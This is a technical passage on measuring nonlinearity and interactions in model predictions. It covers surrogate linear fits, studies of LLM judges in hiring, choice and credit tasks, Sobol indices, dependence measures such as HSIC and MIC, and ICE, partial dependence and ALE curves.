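A high linearity score is weak evidence that a model is linear. The following functions are clearly nonlinear, yet a linear fit reproduces most of their variance when the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Function | Linearity score |
|---|---|
| x² | 0.94 |
| x³ | 0.84 |
| 0 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0.75 |
| x1·x2 | 0.86 |

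None of these functions ever falls as an input rises, and a rising line captures much of such a pattern, whatever its exact shape. The slope of x² goes from 0 to 2 over this range, and the third function is flat except for one jump. The product x1·x2 is entirely interaction, in the sense that neither input has any effect when the other is zero. It still scores 0.86 here, but it scores 0 when the inputs are independent standard normals.

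Psychologists encountered this problem when they began to model human experts in the same way. In 1960, Paul Hoffman proposed describing a clinician's judgments with a regression on the information the clinician had seen. Such regressions often fitted well, and in *Simple Models or Simple Processes?* (1968), Lewis Goldberg asked whether the experts' thinking was as simple as the models. Hoffman called the regressions "paramorphic", meaning that they can reproduce a person's judgments without describing how the person reached them.

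Part of the good fit came from how researchers prepared the data. Robyn Dawes explains in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that they coded each predictor so that the outcome consistently rose or fell with it. A predictor that is best at a middle value, such as body temperature, could be entered as the distance from that value. This removes one of the patterns that a line fits worst. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that linear models approximate judgments well whenever the judgment consistently rises or falls with each input, even if the judge's rule is not linear.

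Comparing a linear model with nonlinear ones is also less informative than it seems, because the result depends on which nonlinear models the researcher tries. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper on language models as annotators, reports Brehmer's view that linear models fit human judgments quite well and that nonlinear components typically account for little of the variance. But *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* attributes earlier failures to find nonlinearity to a lack of good nonlinear models. It reanalyzes Paul Meehl's data on clinicians who judged patients' mental disorders from profiles of their scores on a personality questionnaire. Models that included the scatter of the scores within each profile fitted these judgments better than the linear model did.

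Human judges, unlike most predictive models, are also inconsistent. Dawes reports that a regression fitted to judges' predictions can predict the real outcomes better than the judges themselves. This is probably because much of what the regression leaves out is random variation from one judgment to the next. In a well-trained neural network, what a linear surrogate leaves out is often what makes the network better than a linear model. An investigator therefore needs to know how much a judge's answers vary on identical cases before treating a low R² as evidence of nonlinearity.

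### Language models as judges

Researchers have recently fitted the same kinds of regressions to the decisions of large language models. The most informative example is *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026). They created 10,800 freelancer profiles by combining every value of attributes such as skills, experience, reputation and daily rate. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate each of the 172,800 pairs from 0 to 10. Because the design includes every combination, the profile attributes are uncorrelated, so their effects can't be confused with one another.

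A regression explained 90% of the variance in the scores, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it applied a weighted sum. This supports additivity more than linearity, because the regression had a separate coefficient for each level of each attribute and so could follow a curve. The daily rate required this, since the model gave lower scores both to freelancers who charged less than the client's 400 euros and to those who charged more. A single straight line would have missed much of this effect.

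A random forest, which can represent interactions, explained 93% of the variance in the cases it was trained on. The small improvement suggests that interactions between the inputs matter little, but another flexible model could probably explain more than 93%. Only about 2.5% of the pairs received different scores when the researchers repeated the question, so randomness can't account for much of the remaining 7%. Some of it may come from project features missing from the inputs. In a separate analysis, for example, lack of experience lowered scores more for large firms' projects than for small firms'.

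A regression with an R² of 0.90 can also make errors large enough to matter. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the regression's typical error was about 0.4 points. That is more than the 0.3 points a candidate lost for having a closely related skill instead of the required one.

Some interactions contribute almost nothing to the variance, and so hardly affect R², but they matter because an audit for discrimination is meant to find them. When all other attributes matched the project perfectly, a man with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower than a man with a European name. But the penalty for too little experience, about 2.25 points on average, was 0.071 points smaller for the man with the Arabic name.

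Linear models can also predict choices between two options. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on everything. Freedman and Toni fitted three surrogates to the choices in 400 training problems and tested them on 100 others:

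| Surrogate | Agreement with the models' choices |
|---|---|
| Linear in log-odds | 80.4% |
| Additive, with separate effects for one-step and two-step differences | 80.5% |
| Lookup table for each combination of differences | 80.6% |

The additive surrogate allows curvature and the lookup table allows interactions, but neither improves the predictions by as much as one percentage point. This is good evidence against strong curvature. It is weaker evidence against interactions, because four differences with five possible values each can form up to 625 combinations, and many would be rare or absent in 400 training problems. For a combination that never occurred in training, the lookup table uses the additive surrogate's prediction.

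In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes discusses linear models whose weights are not optimally fitted, including models that weight every input equally. The weights did matter in the linear surrogate, where equal weights matched only 69.2% of the language models' choices, about 11 percentage points fewer than the fitted weights.

Freedman and Toni also checked the surrogate by changing the inputs. In 314 cases, a language model named one attribute as most important, but a different attribute contributed most to the choice in the linear surrogate. Removing the surrogate's top attribute from the question changed the choice in 59% of these cases, while removing the attribute that the language model had named changed it in 36%. The linear surrogate was therefore a better guide to what affected the choice than the language model's own explanation.

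Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied a similar method to credit decisions by five language models. They measured the fit by the AUC, which is the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen refused one. The AUC was between 0.907 and 0.944 for the language models, compared with 0.776 for a bank's historical decisions. A high AUC is even weaker evidence of linearity than a high R², because it depends only on the order of the applicants. A model that passes a weighted sum through any increasing curve has the same AUC as one that uses the sum directly. Although the language models' decisions were predictable, they were not accurate, agreeing with the bank's classification in only 44% to 54% of cases, when guessing would achieve 50%.

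### Examining the residuals

Plotting the linear surrogate's residuals against each input can show what kind of nonlinearity is present. A bend in the average residual is a sign of curvature. In the three-input example, the residuals are x2² − 1 + x1·x3. When they are plotted against x2, their average follows a parabola, rising from −1 at x2 = 0 to 3 at x2 = 2 or −2.

In the plot against x1, the average residual is zero everywhere, but the standard deviation grows from 1.41 at x1 = 0 to 2.45 at x1 = 2 or −2. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, this widening can't be noise, so the effect of some other input must depend on x1. To find that input, the investigator can split the cases by the value of each of the other inputs in turn and plot each group separately. The residuals rise by an average of 0.8 for each unit of x1 when x3 is positive and fall by the same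 amount when x3 is negative.

With many inputs, looking at every pair of plots is impractical. The investigator can instead correlate the additive surrogate's residuals with each product of two inputs, which gives 190 products for twenty inputs. This finds interactions that resemble a product but can miss others, and correlated inputs can again make it hard to tell which pair is responsible. Similarly, a bend in the plot against one input may come from the model's curved dependence on another input that is correlated with it.

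An investigator can also use residuals to find small groups for which the surrogate is badly wrong. Suppose a model predicts x for 98% of cases and −x for the other 2%, where x is a standard normal variable in both groups. The best line through the predictions is 0.96·x, and the linearity score is 0.92, the same as for Eshbaugh's medical network. For the 2%, the surrogate gets the direction of the effect wrong. These few cases account for about 98% of the total squared residuals, so they are easy to find, for example by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the squared residual from the inputs. The tree's branches describe the regions with large errors, which the investigator can confirm with new queries.

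In Eshbaugh's second California experiment, the score was about 0.65 in the middle of the income range but 0.29 for the 10% of cases with the lowest incomes. Eshbaugh attributes this drop to highly nonlinear behaviour in that group. Part of it may instead occur because R² divides the squared error by the variance of the predictions, which is usually smaller within a narrow group. For example, a surrogate with a typical error of 0.5 scores 0.94 if the predictions have a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.31 if it is 0.6.

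It is therefore better to compare groups by the size of their residuals in the units of the prediction. For a rent model with a tolerance of 20 euros, the investigator would count the flats in each district with residuals larger than that. A district where 30% of flats exceed the tolerance needs a closer look even if the linearity score for the whole city is 0.98.

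## Comparing correlation with general measures of dependence

A linear surrogate treats all the inputs at once. With logged data, an investigator can also examine each input separately by comparing a measure of only the straight-line relationship between the input and the prediction with a measure that detects a relationship of any shape. If the second is well above the first, the relationship is probably not a straight line. The comparison needs no new queries, but it is reliable only if both measures are on the same scale, and many popular measures of dependence are on a different scale from correlation.

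### Correlation and the correlation ratio

The Pearson correlation, r, between an input and the prediction is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Its square is the share of the variance in the predictions that the best-fitting straight line in that input alone explains.

The correlation ratio replaces the best line with the best curve:

η² = Var(average prediction at each value of xj) / Var(f)

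Sensitivity analysts call η² the first-order Sobol index. It is never smaller than r², because a straight line is one possible curve. The two are equal only if the average prediction is linear in xj, so the gap between them is the share of variance that comes from the bend in that average.

When the inputs are independent, the numerator is the variance of the input's main effect. In the three-input example f = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3, that variance is 4 for x1, 2 for x2 and 0 for x3, out of a total variance of 7.

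| Input | Squared correlation | Correlation ratio | Gap | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 5/7 |
| x2 | 0 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |

The gap detects all of the curvature in x2 but none of the effect of x3, because x3 never changes the average prediction. The total Sobol index, explained below, is positive for x3.

To estimate the correlation ratio from 1,000 logged cases, the investigator can sort them by the input, divide them into 20 groups of 50 and compare the groups' average predictions. These averages differ by chance, so even an irrelevant input gets a ratio of about 19/999, or 0.02. With 100 groups of ten, this rises to 0.10. Shuffling the predictions among the cases and repeating the calculation shows how large a ratio can arise by chance. Using too few groups can hide a real dependence. If the investigator splits the cases into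 two groups at x2 = 0, the average of x2² is 1 in both, so the ratio does not detect the curvature.

Rank correlation is a quicker check for some curves. Spearman's version replaces each value with its position in the sorted list and computes an ordinary correlation. As *A novel piecewise-linear method for detecting associations between variables* explains, it can detect nonlinear relationships only if they consistently rise or consistently fall. For f = x³ with a standard normal input, the Pearson correlation is 0.77 and the rank correlation is 1. The difference is a sign of curvature. For f = x², which falls and then rises, both correlations are 0.

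### The total Sobol index

An input's total Sobol index is the share of variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are held fixed. With x1 and x2 fixed in the three-input example, the prediction varies only through x1·x3, with variance x1². This variance averages 1, so the total index of x3 is 1/7. The three total indices sum to 8/7 because the interaction counts towards both x1 and x3.

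If the inputs are independent, the total index minus the correlation ratio is the share of variance from interactions that involve the input. Here the difference is 1/7 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1/7 for x3. An investigator who has all three numbers for an input can therefore measure both its curvature and its interactions.

The total index usually requires query access. The investigator replaces x3 in a case with a new random value, keeps the other inputs fixed and records the change in prediction. Half the average squared change is the variance due to x3. In the example, the change is x1 times the difference between two independent values of x3, so its square averages 2 and the variance due to x3 is 1.

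Estimating Sobol indices can take many queries. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) reports that an efficient design needs p·(d + 2) queries, where d is the number of inputs and p is the sample size. With 20 inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 22,000 queries.

### Measures that are zero only for independent variables

x3 doesn't change the average prediction, but it does change the spread, which is visible in logged data. For cases with a given x3, the variance of the predictions is (2 + x3)² + 2, which is 2 at x3 = −2, 6 at x3 = 0 and 18 at x3 = 2. A measure that compares whole distributions can detect this change. Da Veiga (2013) proposed such measures in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* because Sobol indices are based only on the variance of the output. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014)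 reports that the two approaches can lead to radically different conclusions when inputs interact.

To compute distance correlation, the investigator takes every pair of cases and records how far apart the inputs are in one table and how far apart the predictions are in another. After adjusting each table so that its rows and columns average zero, the investigator correlates the two tables. The result for a whole population is 0 only if the input and the prediction are independent, and 1 only if they lie exactly on a straight line. A value in between could come from a curve or from the influence of other inputs, and the investigator can't tell which from the number alone.

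Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the prediction, usually in bits. It is also 0 only when the two are independent, but it has no upper limit. If a continuous prediction depends on a single continuous input, their mutual information is normally infinite, whether the relationship is straight or curved. Estimates from a finite sample depend on how the investigator groups or smooths the data.

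The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) resembles distance correlation but uses similarities between values, calculated with a function called a kernel. A common kernel gives 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Novello and colleagues explain that, with suitable kernels and bounded inputs and outputs, HSIC is 0 only under independence. HSIC is easiest to calculate for two yes/no variables with a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. It is then the sum of the squared differences between the actual probability of each combination and its probability under independence. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for 80% of images when a certain region is visible and 40% when it is hidden, and the region is visible in half the images. Each of the four probabilities differs by 0.1 from its value under independence, so HSIC is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. This number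 means little by itself because it depends on the kernel.

Sourav Chatterjee's coefficient is simpler. The investigator sorts the n cases by the input, writes down the rank of each prediction in that order and adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring ranks:

ξ = 1 − 3·(sum of differences) / (n² − 1)

In a large sample, ξ approaches 0 only if the input and the prediction are independent, and 1 only if the input completely determines the prediction. For 100 cases on a rising line, sorted by input, the ranks of consecutive predictions differ by 1, so ξ is 1 − 297/9,999 = 0.97. For 100 cases on a U-shaped curve, almost all of these differences are 2, so ξ is 0.94, while the Pearson correlation is about 0.

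*Exact Detection Thresholds and Minimax Optimality of Chatterjee's Correlation Coefficient* (2021) lists the coefficient's advantages, including fast computation and the ability to detect any fixed form of dependence with enough data. However, the coefficient has low power, meaning that it often misses weak dependence. In *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, Shi, Drton and Han (2020) compared it with three older rank measures and recommended the older ones for testing independence. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) reports that the weakest dependence the test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with the usual n^(−1/2). Detecting dependence ten times weaker therefore takes 10,000 times as many cases instead of 100 times as many. The same paper proposes a revised coefficient that comes close to the usual rate. Low power matters less for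 a model with three influential inputs than for one with hundreds of weak ones.

These measures help with inputs like x3. If the inputs are independent and x3 has only an additive effect, the prediction can depend on x3 only if the average prediction changes with x3. Clear dependence with a correlation ratio of 0 is therefore evidence that x3 interacts with other inputs.

The absence of dependence proves much less, as an example by Novello and colleagues shows. Three independent inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the output is 1 if x1 is below 1 and exactly one of x2 and x3 is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 in a quarter of cases whatever the value of x2, so x2 and the output are independent. Every measure in this section that uses only logged pairs of x2 and the output is therefore zero, even though the total Sobol index of x2 is 2/3.

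### Why the gap is hard to read

Subtracting r² from one of these general measures does not give the amount of nonlinearity. The following values illustrate this for a linear model, f = x1 + √3·x2, with independent standard normal inputs. All of them describe the relationship between x1 and the prediction.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Squared Pearson correlation | 0.25 |
| Correlation ratio | 0.25 |
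| Squared rank correlation | 0.23 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.21 |
| Chatterjee's coefficient | 0.14 |
| Mutual information | 0.21 bits |

Only the correlation ratio gives a gap of zero. The others give negative gaps, so moderate curvature could raise the gap to zero and go unnoticed.

Converting mutual information to the scale of r² doesn't solve the problem. For jointly normal variables, 1 − 2^(−2I) equals r², where I is the mutual information in bits. But if f = x1 + x2 and the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the mutual information between f and x1 is 0.72 bits, which converts to 0.63, while r² is 0.50. The model is linear, so the gap of 0.13 comes only from the shape of the distributions.

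An investigator can compute a general measure for both the model's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate on the same cases. If the model is linear, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the two values are equal. A difference larger than sampling error is therefore evidence of nonlinearity, although its size still has no simple interpretation.

The best-known proposal subtracts r² from the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which David Reshef and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets* (2011). To calculate MIC, the investigator lays many grids over a plot of the input against the prediction. For each grid, they compute the mutual information between rows and columns and divide it by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. MIC is the largest result from any grid. *A New Algorithm to Optimize Maximal Information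 Coefficient* gives the usual limit on the number of cells in a grid as n^0.6, which is 63 for 1,000 cases.

Reshef and colleagues proposed MIC − r² as a measure of nonlinearity. It relies on a property they call equitability. *MICRAT*, a paper on gene networks, describes this as giving similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different types. An excess of MIC over r² reliably indicates nonlinearity only if noisy linear relationships have a MIC close to their r². The linear model in the table doesn't, even with unlimited data. Its mutual information is 0.21 bits, which MIC divides by at least 1 bit, so its MIC can't exceed 0.21, while its r² is 0.25. In small samples, MIC can instead exceed r² for a linear relationship, because choosing the best of many grids inflates MIC.

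Noah Simon and Robert Tibshirani criticised MIC's power in a comment on the paper. In their simulations, distance correlation detected the relationship more often than MIC for every shape except a rapidly oscillating sine wave. Even the Pearson correlation was sometimes more powerful than MIC, including for straight lines.

MIC is also difficult to compute. *A Novel Algorithm for the Precise Calculation of the Maximal Information Coefficient* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2014) compared the standard algorithm with an exhaustive search on fruit fly gene data and found a mean squared difference of 0.18. A typical error would then be about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make MIC − r² useless. However, the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival algorithm. *A practical tool for maximal information coefficient analysis* (Albanese, Riccadonna and colleagues, 2018) provides software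 for newer estimators with less bias and variance. But even with better estimates, MIC isn't on the same scale as r², so the correlation ratio remains the better choice for measuring curvature.

### Correlated inputs

Even the correlation ratio can be misleading when inputs are correlated, because one input's effect can appear in another's ratio. Suppose a model predicts x1² and ignores x2, but the two inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. Then x2 has a correlation ratio of 0.41 and a squared correlation of 0 with the predictions. General measures of dependence have the same problem. In logged data with correlated inputs, a gap between the correlation ratio and the squared correlation shows that the predictions vary nonlinearly with x2 across the population, but not that the model uses x2.

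### Masking regions of an image

An investigator who can choose the inputs avoids this problem by varying them independently. Novello and colleagues did this to find which parts of an image matter to a classifier. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and made hundreds of altered versions, giving each of the 49 patches a 50% chance of being blacked out. They then calculated the HSIC between whether each patch was blacked out and the classifier's score, and treated patches with a high HSIC as important.

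They tested the method on 1,000 images and four classifiers, using either 764 or 1,536 queries per image. In the Deletion test, they blacked out the image from the most important pixels to the least, and a lower average score is better because it means that the prediction collapsed quickly. In the Insertion test, they started from a black image and revealed the most important pixels first, so a higher average is better. The results for one classifier, ResNet50, were:

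| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 queries | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.1 |

RISE is an older method that averages random masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for the masked image. HSIC had the best Deletion score of the black-box methods for all four classifiers, and RISE had the best Insertion score. Novello and colleagues suggest this is because HSIC produces sharper maps, which favour Deletion, while RISE spreads importance more widely.

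Later work supports only part of this. *Less is More* (2025) gave both methods 500 queries per image on nine ImageNet models. They took about the same time, so HSIC's earlier speed advantage came from using fewer queries. RISE again had the better Insertion score on all nine models, while HSIC had the better Deletion score on only five. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), the peaks of HSIC maps consistently fell in regions that RISE also rated highly. The choice of method could still affect conclusions, because the rankings of six models based on HSIC and RISE maps had a correlation of 0.71, which was not statistically significant with so few models.

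The tests may also be unreliable, because a half-black image is unlike anything in the training data. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) warns that this difference often makes poor maps look better than good ones.

A patch is either visible or black, so this method can't measure curvature, but it can test for interactions. Novello and colleagues calculate the HSIC of two patches together and subtract the HSIC of each patch alone. They can reuse the same queries for all 1,176 pairs. In a picture of a puma, the strongest single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2, while the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2. The researchers chose their example images for their clear interactions, so the examples don't show how common interactions are.

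Subtracting two inputs' individual HSIC scores from their joint score gives a valid measure of their interaction only with a special kernel. In a three-input example in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026), an ordinary kernel gives x1 an HSIC of 0.0179 but the pair x1 and x2 only 0.0136, so the calculated interaction is negative. The paper identifies this as a general obstacle to interpreting HSIC, because adding an input to a group can lower the group's score.

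Even with the special kernel, a positive interaction score doesn't prove that the prediction function contains an interaction. Suppose a linear model's score is x1 + x2, where each patch contributes 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is black. With the special kernel for the patches and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 for the model's score, each patch has an HSIC of 0.054, and the pair has an interaction score of 0.022. The interaction comes from the output kernel, in which a difference of 2 doesn't count as twice a difference of 1. To test for an interaction in the model's score itself, the investigator would have to compare the scores with both patches visible, each visible alone, and neither visible.

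Other researchers have searched for combinations of regions directly. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started from HSIC maps and added regions one at a time, choosing each for its effect alongside those already selected. For misclassified photographs of birds, this raised the average highest confidence in the correct species from 0.25 to 0.45. The 2025 version, which has the same main title, used up to 1,660 queries per image and scored better than HSIC and RISE on Deletion and Insertion for all nine models. However, it had more than three times as many queries as they did, and it selects regions by criteria close to what the two tests measure. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding one region at a time can miss the best small combination, since some regions matter only together.

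## Drawing the effect of one input

A measure of dependence can show that the predictions depend nonlinearly on an input, but not where or for which cases. An investigator who can query the model can find this out by plotting curves, commonly individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, partial dependence or accumulated local effects (ALE). These curves all have the same shape if the input doesn't interact with any other. If it does, and the inputs are also correlated, one type of curve can be straight and another bent for the same model.

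### ICE curves

An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. Alex Goldstein and colleagues introduced these curves. To draw them for an input xj, the investigator takes the following steps:

1. Draw a sample of cases from the reference distribution, for example 200.
2. Choose the values of xj to try, such as 20 quantiles of its observed values.
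3. For each case, replace xj with each of these values in turn, keep the other inputs and record the prediction.
4. Join each case's predictions into a line.
5. Subtract each line's own average from it, so that all the lines are centred at the same height.

This takes 200 × 20 = 4,000 queries. The last step, centring, removes differences unrelated to xj. In the three-input example, f = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3, a case with x2 = 3 has predictions 9 units higher than a case with x2 = 0 and the same x3, but their curves for x1 are parallel. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proves that any differences left after centring come from interactions between xj and other inputs.

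| Centred ICE curves | Curvature | Interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and identical | No | No | x1 in 2·x1 + x2² |
| Straight with different slopes | No | Yes | x1 in the three-input example |
| Bent and identical | Yes | No | x2 in the three-input example |
| Bent with different shapes | Yes | Yes | x2 in x2²·x3 |

Only the first row shows a constant slope. A trained model's curves are never perfectly straight, so it helps to fit a line to each curve and record the line's slope and the largest distance between the two. A distance above the tolerance is evidence of curvature, and the investigator can count the cases that exceed it. A wide spread of slopes is evidence of interaction. For x1 in the three-input example, all the distances are 0, and the slopes have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

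ICE curves don't show which other input causes an interaction. Colouring each curve by the value of another input can help, but Herbinger and colleagues note that patterns become hard to see when the interactions are complex.

### Partial dependence

The partial dependence curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of the uncentred ICE curves at each value of xj. It needs no further queries.

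An average of straight lines is straight, so if the partial dependence curve bends, at least some of the ICE curves must bend too, and the model has curvature in that input. A straight partial dependence curve is much weaker evidence of linearity, because averaging can cancel out bends and hide interactions, as in the earlier example of x2²·x3. The partial dependence curve is therefore best drawn on top of the ICE curves, not alone.

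### Accumulated local effects

ICE and partial dependence move each case across the whole range of xj, which can produce unrealistic inputs. ALE moves each case only a short distance. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives the following procedure:

1. Divide the range of xj into intervals that contain about equal numbers of cases.
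2. For each case, find the interval that contains its value of xj. Query the model with xj at the lower end of that interval and again at the upper end, keeping the case's other inputs.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

Suppose the model is x1·x3 and there are six cases, two in each of three intervals of x1. Moving x1 across an interval of width 1 changes a case's prediction by its value of x3.

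| Interval of x1 | Changes in prediction | Average change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Before the last step, the ALE curve passes through 0, 0.5, 2 and 4.5, which are the values of x1²/2. x3 averages 1.5 over all six cases, so the partial dependence is the straight line 1.5·x1, which passes through 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Every ICE curve is also straight. The ALE curve bends because cases with a higher x1 tend to have a higher x3.

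ALE needs two queries per case, regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence needs one query per case for each grid value, so a grid of 50 values takes 25 times as many queries. Apley compared the two methods on a model that predicted the log-odds of earning more than $50,000 for 30,162 people in the 1994 US census. An ALE curve with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds, a partial dependence curve with 100 values took about 9 minutes, and the curves were nearly identical. The log-odds rose with age until about 50 and then fell, so no increasing transformation of the output could make the average effect of age linear.

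The individual prediction changes that are averaged to make an ALE curve show interactions that the curve itself doesn't. In the first interval of the six-case example, one case's prediction changes by 0 and the other's by 1, and only an interaction can cause this difference. The investigator can plot the spread of these changes for each interval without running the model again.

For a pair of inputs, Apley divides their joint range into rectangular cells and makes four queries per case, one for each corner of its cell. The change in the prediction along one edge, minus the change along the opposite edge, is the interaction within that cell. Adding up these interactions and removing the two main effects gives a surface that is flat if the inputs don't interact. In the census model, increasing working hours from 35 to 80 a week raised this surface by 0.3 at age 25 and lowered it by 0.5 at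 age 75. The main effect of the extra hours was about 1.1, so the log-odds still rose at both ages, by about 1.4 at age 25 and 0.6 at age 75.

### Correlated inputs

The six-case example is a small version of a general result. Let f = x1·x3, where x1 and x3 are standard normal variables with correlation r. Among cases with a given x1, the average of x3 is r·x1.

Partial dependence uses the overall average of x3, which is 0, at every value of x1, so its curve is flat. ALE averages the slope of the prediction in x1 among cases near each value of x1. That slope is x3, which averages r·x1 among those cases, and adding up the average slopes from 0 gives r·x1²/2. The average prediction among cases with a given x1 is x1 times their average x3, or r·x1².

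| Curve for x1 | Formula | Change from x1 = 0 to 2 if r = 0.8 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | x1·x3 | 2·x3 | The change in one case's prediction if only its x1 changes |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | The change in the average prediction if every case's x1 is set to the same new value |
| ALE | r·x1²/2 | 1.6 | The sum of the average effects of small changes in x1, each measured on cases already near that value |
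| Average given x1 | r·x1² | 3.2 | The difference in predictions between groups of cases with different values of x1 |

(Apley gives the centred ALE curve for this model as r·(x1² − 1), but his own definition leads to half that.)

The model is linear in x1 at every value of x3, but the slope depends on x3. Only the ICE curves show both the linearity and the interaction. The ALE curve bends because it averages the slopes of different cases at each value of x1, and the cases near x1 = 2 have steeper slopes on average than those near x1 = 0.

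ALE can also hide curvature. If f = x1² − 2.5·x1·x3 and r = 0.8, the slope in x1 is 2·x1 − 2.5·x3. The average slope among cases with a given x1 is 2·x1 − 2.5·0.8·x1 = 0, so the ALE curve is flat even though every ICE curve is a parabola. The partial dependence curve is x1² and shows the curvature correctly.

Apley argues that it is unclear whether the flat curve or the parabola is the more meaningful main effect of x1 in x1·x3, and calls the debate "largely academic" because strong interactions make main effects hard to interpret alone. But the choice matters for a linearity check, because someone who sees only the ALE curve would wrongly report that the function is curved in x1.

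The investigator can avoid the problem by measuring curvature one case at a time. For each case, they query the model at three equally spaced values of x1 close to the case's own value and compare the two changes in prediction. For x1·x3, the two changes are equal in every case, whatever the correlation. This method takes three queries per case and, like ALE, stays close to realistic inputs. Averaging the differences between the two changes within each interval shows where the curvature is, but positive and negative differences can cancel out, so it helps to look at the individual differences too.

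If the model is additive, correlation between inputs doesn't distort ALE or partial dependence curves. For x1 + x2², both methods give a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2, up to a constant. The average prediction given x1 still mixes in the effect of x2 when the two are correlated.

A trained model's partial dependence curve can also bend because the model is extrapolating to combinations of inputs that never occurred in the data. Apley simulated 200 cases in which x1 and x2 were almost equal, set the target to x1 + x2² and trained a decision tree. The ALE curves came close to the true line and parabola, while the partial dependence curves were far off. When Apley added noise to the target and used a neural network instead of the tree, ALE was accurate in all 50 repetitions, and partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful. The partial dependence curves were still correct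 averages of each model's predictions, but many of those predictions were extrapolations.

### Turning curves into numbers

Comparing curves by eye for many inputs or models is slow and subjective. Christoph Molnar, Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl proposed two numbers to summarize ALE curves in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-hoc Interpretability* (2020). Main effect complexity measures how far the curves are from straight lines, and interaction strength measures how much of the variation in the model's predictions the curves do not explain.

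Main effect complexity is based on the number of straight segments needed to approximate each ALE curve to a stated tolerance. A simple version counts the segments needed to reproduce at least 95% of each curve's variance, then averages the counts over the inputs, giving more weight to curves with more variance.

In the three-input example with independent inputs, the ALE curve for x1 is a line and needs one segment. The curve for x2 is a parabola and needs three, because one segment reproduces none of its variance, two reproduce 88% and three reproduce about 96%. The curve for x3 is flat. Each curve is weighted by its variance, which is 4 for x1, 2 for x2 and 0 for x3, so the average number of segments is (4·1 + 2·3)/6 = 1.7, compared with 1 for a jointly linear model.

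The number of segments depends heavily on the tolerance. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single line reproduces 94% of the variance of x², so the curve needs two segments at a 95% threshold but only one at 90%. A threshold in the units of the prediction, such as 20 euros of rent, is easier to interpret. A count above 1 doesn't prove curvature. For x1·x3 with r = 0.8, the ALE curve for x1 is a parabola and needs three segments, just like the curve for x2.

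Interaction strength is the share of the variance in the predictions that the sum of all the ALE curves does not explain. In the three-input example, this share is 1/7, the same as for the best additive surrogate.

As with other additive surrogates, correlation makes this number too small. For x1·x3, subtracting the two ALE curves leaves x1·x3 − r·(x1² + x3²)/2, and the interaction strength is

(1 − r²)² / (1 + r²)

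This is 1 for r = 0, 0.45 for r = 0.5 and 0.08 for r = 0.8, although the model is a pure interaction in every case.

Friedman and Bogdan Popescu's H-statistic uses partial dependence instead. For each input, it measures the share of the variance in the predictions that comes from that input's interactions with the others. If the inputs are independent, it equals the total Sobol index minus the correlation ratio. Herbinger and colleagues point out that there is no agreed value at which an interaction counts as strong, and that the statistic relies on the same unrealistic inputs as partial dependence.

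*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) compares two measures of an input's importance. The main effect is the variance of the input's ALE curve. For the total effect, the paper adds up the changes in prediction along many separate paths through the data, without averaging across paths first. This gives a collection of curves, and the total effect is the variance of them all taken together. The total effect is never smaller than the main effect, and the two are equal only if the model is additive in that input. A large gap therefore indicates interaction, even when the inputs are correlated.

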